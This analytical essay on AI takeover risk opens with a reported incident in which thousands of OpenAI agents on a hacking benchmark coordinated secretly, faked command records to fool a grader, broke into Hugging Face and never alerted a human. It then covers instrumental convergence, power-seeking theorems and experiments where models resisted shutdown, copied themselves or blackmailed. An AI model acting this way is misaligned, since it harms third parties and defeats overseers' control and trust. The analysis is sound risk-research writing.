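Two months later, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a situation that nobody had designed to elicit an attack.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. The company wanted to measure the agents' full ability, so it ran them without the usual cyber safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. They had no direct internet access and were supposed to work alone.

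The agents did share a service called Artifactory, from which they could install software packages. Agents in training had been using it since May to leave one another notes. In early July they overloaded it, and OpenAI took the compromised copy offline. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from the agents' messages and from transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible created a folder in Artifactory whose name was a request for help. Other agents could see the name and reply with folders of their own. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

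The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent most of the next two days trying to get round it.

One agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work, and hundreds of others took part. They built easier versions of the target programs and looked for ways to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the grading. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the rest. Agents in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts successfully faked a record of a command they had run, though METR found only small trials of the technique.

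On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to expose private data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. Most of the agents on the message board stopped what they were doing and joined in. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from access to a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines.

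About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

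### What the agents were trying to do

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in passwords or shared computers. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier records. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the agents looked to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's account fits the events better, because the agents could already calculate the flags and were looking for a way to make them appear honestly earned. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test.

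The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this an attempt to manipulate a real person. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and one justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". None of the agents tried to alert a human. They put far more effort into deceiving the automated scorer than into hiding from people.

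These findings rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave the model most of the reading. According to Platformer, they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also had no time to check in detail how it had classified the 100 agents' motives.

Even so, the agents clearly pass the first two parts of the test of intent. Most would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face if someone had handed them the scorer's code. They also found another route when one failed. For example, when Hugging Face blocked some of their requests as automated traffic, they went through a customer's computer at another company.

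The evidence from different settings is mixed. Agents had shown similar behaviour in training since May, on tasks as ordinary as completing a spreadsheet, but impossible tasks made it much more likely. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. These results are preliminary and come from a single benchmark, but they suggest that the tendency depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the agents.

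The agents' goals came from several sources. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, although about a quarter of the 100 agents had received assignments from other agents. OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating and that one of the research model's training runs had made it more likely to probe systems it wasn't supposed to touch. Getting the passwords was an instrumental goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is compatible with the view of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents broke into the company without malice, but intent doesn't require malice.

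Their intent was also far narrower than the intent to outcompete humans.

| | Hugging Face agents | A system that intends to outcompete humans |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A pass on a test | Control of resources or decisions that people depend on |
| Duration | Until the test ended | As long as people could take control back |
| Role of people | Mostly irrelevant to the plan | Opponents, or workers the system must keep |
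| Known settings | Mainly impossible tasks, without the usual safeguards | Anywhere it has enough access |

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a passage quoted by Platformer that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her personal judgement is easier to defend for coordination and hacking than for goals. Hundreds of copies of one model found each other, divided up the work and made sacrifices for the group. This makes it much easier to believe that copies could act together against people, but nothing in the transcripts suggests that they had that goal.

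The gap may be smaller than the difference in goals suggests, because agents had already taken control of computers as a means to an end. On 19 July other agents in OpenAI's cyber tests gained administrator rights over part of the company's cloud system. A system with a larger task might have reason to take control of more computers. But these agents never had to decide whether to seriously harm people to pass a test. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

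### Is the argument empty without intent?

A sceptic can object that the question assumes the hard part, which is that the system would come to intend to outcompete humans. Almost any disaster follows if you assume enough. Nobody worries about the world's electricians, although they could probably bring down civilisation if they all intended to.

Karnofsky replies that very few things could end civilisation even if they tried. A hostile chess program, for example, would endanger no one. Its P(success | intent, access) is practically zero, so its intentions make no difference to the risk. If that probability is close to one, the risk is almost as large as P(intent). We can therefore use the conditional probability to identify the systems whose goals we need to know, though not to work out what those goals are.

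The example of the electricians shows that this reply needs a qualification. Electricians have the necessary power, but P(intent) is tiny because millions of people with separate minds and families would have to adopt the same plan. Copies of one AI model don't offer the same reassurance. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, although they had different tasks and nobody had told them to cooperate.

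The sceptic is still right that Karnofsky does not estimate the probability of intent, but his reply is a reason to look for intent before giving a system dangerous access. Armed forces treat people with similar power this way. The US Air Force screens the officers who could launch nuclear missiles and requires more than one of them to act together, even without evidence that any of them wants a war. Screening an AI model is harder because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4 appeared to do.

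## Is a drive for self-preservation necessary?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, a goal that doesn't require a desire to survive. Yet many people assume that an AI system would turn against humans only if it had an instinct to survive and dominate, and sceptics argue that machines have no reason to acquire one.

### Why machines might lack the instinct

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fear of a robot takeover confuses intelligence with motivation (*We’re told to fear robots*, Popular Science, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*). In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced our brains. Engineers design AI systems, he argues, so a system could be brilliant and still be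 as selfless as the shmoos, cartoon creatures that cook themselves for people to eat.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in their Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They are probably right that nothing in AI development closely resembles the struggle that gave animals a fear of death. But the contrast with evolution is not complete, because developers train models on human writing, which is full of people who want to live, and they keep and copy the models that perform best.

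### Instrumental convergence

The usual reply is that a system can have a reason to stay switched on without an instinct for self-preservation. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will develop "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists four of them: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from changes, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Omohundro gave the example of a chess program, which can't win any more games if somebody unplugs it.

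The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the standard version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. It holds that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker makes a very similar point when he separates intelligence from motivation. The two men disagree about what follows, because Bostrom thinks very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones.

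Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody programmed it to value its existence. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective. Both points are fair, but the first helps only with tasks that end soon, and the second assumes that designers know how to build in the safeguards.

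Pinker also finds it absurd that a system could be clever enough to rewire people's brains and yet misunderstand what they had asked for, since interpreting intentions is part of intelligence. His own distinction between intelligence and motivation weakens this objection, because a system can understand what people meant and lack the motivation to do it. Some of the Hugging Face agents carried on with the attack after writing that it was unethical.

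### A toy model of shutdown

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a system and failing is worth 0. With probability p, people will shut the system down before it finishes. The system can prevent this for certain, at a cost of k. Its expected results are

- do nothing: 1 − p
- prevent shutdown: 1 − k.

A system that places no value on its own existence can still have a reason to prevent its shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose achieving the goal is worth 1 and being shut down first is worth 0. Let p be the probability of shutdown if the system does nothing, and k the value it loses by preventing shutdown. Doing nothing is then worth 1 − p and prevention 1 − k, so prevention is better only if p > k. If k is 0.05 and p is 0.01, doing nothing is worth 0.99 and prevention 0.95, so the system does nothing. If p is 0.3, doing nothing is worth 0.70 and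 prevention is still worth 0.95, so the system prevents its shutdown.

The longer a task takes, the more reason the system has to resist being shut down. If people have a 0.1 per cent chance of shutting it down on any given day, then p, the chance that they do so before it finishes, is only 0.7 per cent for a task that takes a week. For a task that takes 52 days, p is just over 5 per cent, and preventing shutdown becomes worthwhile.

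LeCun's safeguards can be added to the model as a penalty, c, in the system's objective for disobeying people. Prevention is then worthwhile for the system only if p > k + c. With p at 0.3 and k at 0.05, any c of 0.25 or more keeps the system obedient. The difficulty is training a system so that c is reliably large, including in situations its developers never thought of.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system should take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous. If the system's own objective values a disaster at −100, success at 1 and shutdown at 0, it does better to accept shutdown whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 101. A training proposal called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea. The system is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence.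 This works only if the system's objective depends on what people want, so it doesn't protect against a system that would count the disaster as a success.

### Danger without self-preservation

The toy model supports the weak reading of the claim, in which self-preservation is a means to another goal. The strong reading could also hold in at least three ways. Separately, a system could be dangerous without ever acting to keep itself running.

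The system might do its damage before anyone intervenes. OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop its runaway training run in September 2026, so a system that needed only one hour would have had no reason to resist being shut down. But the damage would also have to last. People can restart a power grid or reclaim stolen money, but a disease keeps spreading after they switch off the system that released it. Even then, some isolated communities might survive, as RAND pointed out in its study.

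People might also keep a harmful system running out of profit or loyalty, whether or not the system wants to survive. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for nearly a century after doctors first warned about it, and the last country to stop selling it for cars did so only in 2021. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. If customers repeatedly keep the systems they are attached to, the surviving systems will tend to be ones that people find hard to switch off. That is a form of selection, though a much weaker one than the natural selection in Pinker's argument.

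Finally, copies of the system might pursue its goal after it is shut down. If the goal needs only one surviving copy, and people stop each of n copies independently with probability p, the chance that they stop them all is p^n. With p at 0.3, that is 0.09 for two copies and 0.027 for three. Since 0.027 is less than the 0.05 that the system would lose by preventing a shutdown, a system with three copies would have no reason to protect any one of them. If people shut down all the copies together, however, the chance goes back to 0.3. A system that made copies of itself for this purpose would still be preserving itself, but companies already run thousands of copies because customers pay for them.

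An experiment with very simple agents suggests more directly that an AI could do harm without a drive for self-preservation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for having no preference between short and long games. The agents learned to choose between the available lengths almost at random, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that such agents are less useful. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields ten, an ordinary agent extends the game and gets ten, while an indifferent one averages 5.5. But an indifferent agent still does as much as it can in whatever time it has, so if its goal were harmful, it would do nearly as much harm per hour as an agent that tried to stay on.

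In each of these cases, the disease, the company that profits, or the other copies still have to persist, even if nothing seeks persistence. This limits the strong reading most where an AI system outcompetes people by holding control over them, because people would keep trying for years to take that control back, and a system that handed it over whenever somebody asked would lose it. An AI system with no tendency to preserve itself could disempower people lastingly only if some people defended it or if nobody could undo the transfer of power.

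### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to answer mathematically the separate question of whether capable systems would usually try to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether the argument for instrumental convergence depends on treating machines like people. They used Markov decision processes, simplified worlds where an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward over time.

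A hypothetical agent can either shut down for good or move permanently to one of three rooms. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these four outcomes, one each, in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or 75 per cent, the best policy avoids shutdown.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under some arrangement of rewards, exchanging shutdown's reward with room A's makes room A best, so every arrangement that favours shutdown has a partner that doesn't. Turner and colleagues use this to show that in many worlds where people can shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning that for any reward function, at least half of the possible rearrangements of its rewards favour avoiding shutdown. The share can be much larger. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*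 (2022) proves that it is at least three quarters in one small world, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from where it is:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. γ measures how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over reward functions. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes from a state, that state's power approaches 2/3 as the agent becomes more patient, because the agent can pick the better outcome.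 Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal, and the paper includes a small world where the more powerful option is best only a third of the time.

The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely and an agent that acts optimally, and real systems meet neither condition. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others is a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power. In the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that learn or act imperfectly. The extended result depends on being able to redirect an agent by changing its goal, and most goals then lead it towards the larger set of outcomes. Turner has since criticised the original paper because it treats reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise, when reward may only shape the agent's learned habits.

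### Carlsmith's use of power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) makes power-seeking part of a longer argument and estimates the probability that each step happens by 2070, assuming the earlier steps do. He hypothesizes that strategic agents will by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power. He contrasts such agents with the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

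| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
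| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. The systems he considers are also superhuman at some tasks, so they are more capable than the system in the argument about access.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on an innate drive either. Staying switched on is one of several kinds of power that the AI systems he describes might seek, along with money and influence over people. But his argument depends on them seeking power in some form, so it is vulnerable to doubts about instrumental convergence.

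### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that the usual arguments for instrumental convergence conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the third claim implies catastrophe, and he argues that nobody has established it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

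In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he listed five challenges to results like Turner and colleagues' theorems. He now raises three objections to those theorems. One is that they are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument depends on systems setting out to disempower people. A system that keeps its options open might use them to help humanity or save the whales.

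Another objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 100 states in the example with three rooms, the highest reward would lie outside it in only 3 of every 103 cases. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy solution. If it's wrong because a sensible agent would see Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, counting states isn't a good guide to what agents do.

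His last objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but this doesn't make the person likely to become one. Upbringing doesn't pick values at random, and neither does training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad raises a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats all reward functions that fit an agent's training as equally likely. If that were so, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino ones.

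These objections are convincing if the theorems are read as predictions about trained systems. The theorems still show that a system can avoid shutdown without a human-like instinct, which Pinker and LeCun had questioned, but they don't show how likely it is to do so. Thorstad is less persuasive about what current models are like. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours for research. It answered that it would not and gave sound moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task.

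If Thorstad's doubts led someone to cut Carlsmith's fourth probability from 65 to 6.5 per cent and leave the others unchanged, the overall risk estimate would fall from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

### Experiments on resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known tests of whether models resist shutdown. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems after triggering the shutdown. In early trials in May 2025, Chin reports, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

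The fuller study covered thirteen models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. Telling them to allow it in the user's message reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they wrote that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

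*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a higher figure, with resistance of up to 97 per cent despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Where the instructions were placed may explain the difference, since developers can put them either in the user's message or in the background text that sets up the model. Chin reports that Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025 and again found some resistance, which instructions reduced but didn't eliminate.

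In 2024 Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying its developers were about to replace it. Chin reports that the model tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. Apollo wanted to find out whether the model could recognise such a strategy, not how often it would use one in ordinary work.

Training can reduce this kind of behaviour. In a May 2026 follow-up to its blackmail study, Anthropic taught a model the reasons behind safety principles and gave it stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But Anthropic found other kinds of misconduct in its newer tests, including secret changes to code, so success on one scenario doesn't show that the underlying tendency has gone.

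### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation of Palisade's results is that the models were trying to finish the task, and the shutdown was an obstacle to that. Developers train them on mathematics and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, and Palisade suggested that this may teach them to get round obstacles, including instructions.

The models may also have resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by telling three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, this should have made them resist more.

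In one of Palisade's tests, models resisted shutdown more often when told that they would never run again. They may have preferred to survive, or they may have been imitating stories in which machines fear death. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how easily training text can produce such behaviour. Models trained on example answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving were then tested in 36 new conversations about shutdown or replacement. They argued for staying on, citing unfinished work and the loss of what they knew about their users. In one conversation that a separate AI judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued openly and neither refused nor deceived anyone.

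Later studies try to tell these explanations apart. One benchmark asks a model to decide whether a new system should replace an old one, first as the old system and then as the new one. A model that exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it would be the one replaced has a bias towards itself that an unfinished task can't explain. Even so, choosing to stay on doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes about its own tests.

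The task explanation, if right, makes little difference to the weak reading. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish mathematics problems is doing what Omohundro predicted, without any instinct for self-preservation. But none of Palisade's models risked causing serious harm by continuing, and Thorstad rightly says that we can infer little from their behaviour about what they would do if a clear shutdown request came with a warning of catastrophe.

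*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weak but consistently positive. It relies on two studies, one of them Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where models sometimes argued that they were valuable to the company. In both studies, models faced a sudden, obvious threat. Neither tested whether a model would quietly hide its abilities or gather resources long before anyone thought of switching it off.

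## Is self-improvement necessary?

Avoiding shutdown gives a system more time but doesn't make it more capable. In the best-known account of how AI could overpower people, a system soon becomes far more capable than humans through recursive self-improvement.

### The intelligence explosion

This account goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it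 under control.

The capability premise of the argument about access requires only a system about as good as skilled people, which human developers could build themselves. Even Good relied on people to build the first ultraintelligent machine. Many copies of a competent system might then be as powerful as the one brilliant machine Good expected, as Karnofsky argued, and Ricón's scenarios in Nintil involve a system that can improve itself only a little. An intelligence explosion would also satisfy the capability premise, and it would make the premise about existing technology unnecessary, because a vastly superhuman system could probably invent whatever it lacked.

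### Benthall's argument

Bostrom built a longer argument on Good's idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates it step by step in order to reject it. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a system will try to improve itself. Machines are easier to improve than brains, so its intelligence will grow faster and faster until it can dominate the world, and its goals probably won't match ours. The growth follows the equation

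dI/dt = O ÷ R.

I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance.

Suppose that a skilled person has an intelligence of 1 and the system starts at the same level. People contribute one unit of effort and the system contributes I units, so O is I + 1. If R stays at 2, the system's intelligence grows exponentially, reaching about 296 after ten years. If improvements get harder to find as the system advances, so that R is also I + 1, its intelligence starts growing at the same rate but continues to gain only one unit a year, reaching 11 after ten years. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on R.

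Benthall expects recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to rise. He treats prediction as a central part of intelligence and asks how a system could get better at it by changing only itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and use faster methods up to the limits of its hardware. It couldn't choose better starting assumptions without evidence, because it couldn't know they were better. That leaves better data, which the system has to interact with the world to collect. He concludes that hardware and data limit self-improvement, and that rules about both may matter more than the design of algorithms.

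These limits are real but may be a long way off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training required to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. They also cite Beren Millidge's view that most such progress really comes from better data, which would support Benthall's case. Benthall says this case is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

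His argument doesn't apply to a system that could outcompete humans without improving itself. He accepts for the sake of argument that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate the world, and disputes only that it could reach that level by rewriting itself. When people develop a system, they supply the data and the hardware. A system with enough access could also get more of both by collecting data through its sensors and renting chips with its bank account.

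### Capability from ordinary development

Human developers have been improving AI quickly without much help from it. They have increased the computation used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold every year. According to one estimate from 2024, before AI agents could do much research, the efficiency of their algorithms was also tripling every year. Together, these gains made training at least 12 times as effective each year.

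Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Using figures from Cunningham and colleagues,

points gained ≈ 6.5 × ln(growth in computation × growth in efficiency).

Growth of 4 × 3 gives about 16 points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 are also about 16 points apart. Ordinary development can therefore produce very large gains even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

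Human researchers can't sustain this rate of progress indefinitely. While efficiency was tripling, leading companies were doubling or tripling their staff each year and acquiring chips at a similar rate. A company with 5,000 researchers that kept tripling their number would need about 295 million after ten years. But the argument about access only requires progress to last until AI systems reach the level of skilled people, which could take much less than ten years.

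### How much AI research does AI do?

People now develop AI with the help of AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude led or did large parts of the task under close direction. None of the measured work reached AL5.

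Anthropic calculated and reported these figures itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to the speed of progress. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for another 64 per cent, research would go 2.4 times as fast, and the 10 per cent left to humans would take up nearly a quarter of the time. Anthropic has already run into this problem because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

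In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). This too is the company's own estimate. METR (2026) had criticised the evidence on AI research in Anthropic's February report because it relied partly on a small staff survey, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

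METR's investigation, published in November, is better evidence. Its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR reached its conclusions independently, but Anthropic supplied the data and redacted much of the report.

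METR's doubling doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in August. Suppose the pace of research rose from 1 to 2, with AI accounting for 0.6 of the increase and more staff and chips for the other 0.4. Without AI the pace would have been 1.4, so AI would have made research about 1.4 times as fast. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

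### Is the feedback strong enough?

Faster research doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. For this to happen, each improvement in AI has to make the next one easier by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. In a simplified form, their condition is

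(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

They put the first factor at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at similar rates, and the third at 6.5. The second must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point improvement, such as the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

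The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent per point. In early 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI helped software engineers. A little over a year later, after AI had gained 16 points, Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. That works out at about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely too high.

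METR's November findings came after this calculation. They make it less reassuring but don't overturn it, since a company can double its pace by adding people and chips as well as by using AI. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably help more than earlier ones did. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. The paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

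An intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design machines, though Good said it "unquestionably" would. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each of which uses half the computation. If AI makes one part a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would then speed up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might also get much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising algorithms, without getting better at running a company or winning over a government, which it would also need to do to outcompete people.

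### Would people have time to respond?

The best objection to leaving out self-improvement is that, without it, AI would stay near human level for some time. People would see its mistakes and could improve their defences or withdraw its access before it became too strong.

But progress driven by people doesn't stop at human level. Within a couple of years, it could turn a system that skilled people can easily outwit into one they can't. A slower pace also gives businesses more time to connect AI systems to their equipment and come to depend on them. Large companies are already adopting agents quickly, so an AI system that took five years to become dangerous might have access to far more sensors and actuators than one that took five months. The objection works well against a sudden seizure of power, but less well against gradual economic displacement, in which no single event forces people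 to respond.

Self-improvement would still make the danger harder to handle. Suppose people recognise a clear warning when AI is 32 ECI points below the level at which it could outcompete them. The table compares three ways AI could gain those 32 points. In the third, the first 8 points take six months, and each further 8 points take half as long as the previous 8.

| | 16 points a year | 32 points a year | Self-improving |
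|---|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to danger | 24 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Time for the last 8 points | 6 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Final lead over a rival three months behind | 4 points | 8 points | 18 points |

The self-improving system takes nearly as long as one that advances at a steady 32 points a year, but covers less than a quarter of the distance in the first half of that time. Halfway through, people who judged by the progress so far would expect the danger to arrive in about 18 months, when they had less than six. The self-improving system would also end up much further ahead of its rivals, so other AI systems would be less able to defend people against it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect a rapid acceleration to leave less time for safeguards and to turn small leads between companies or countries into large ones.

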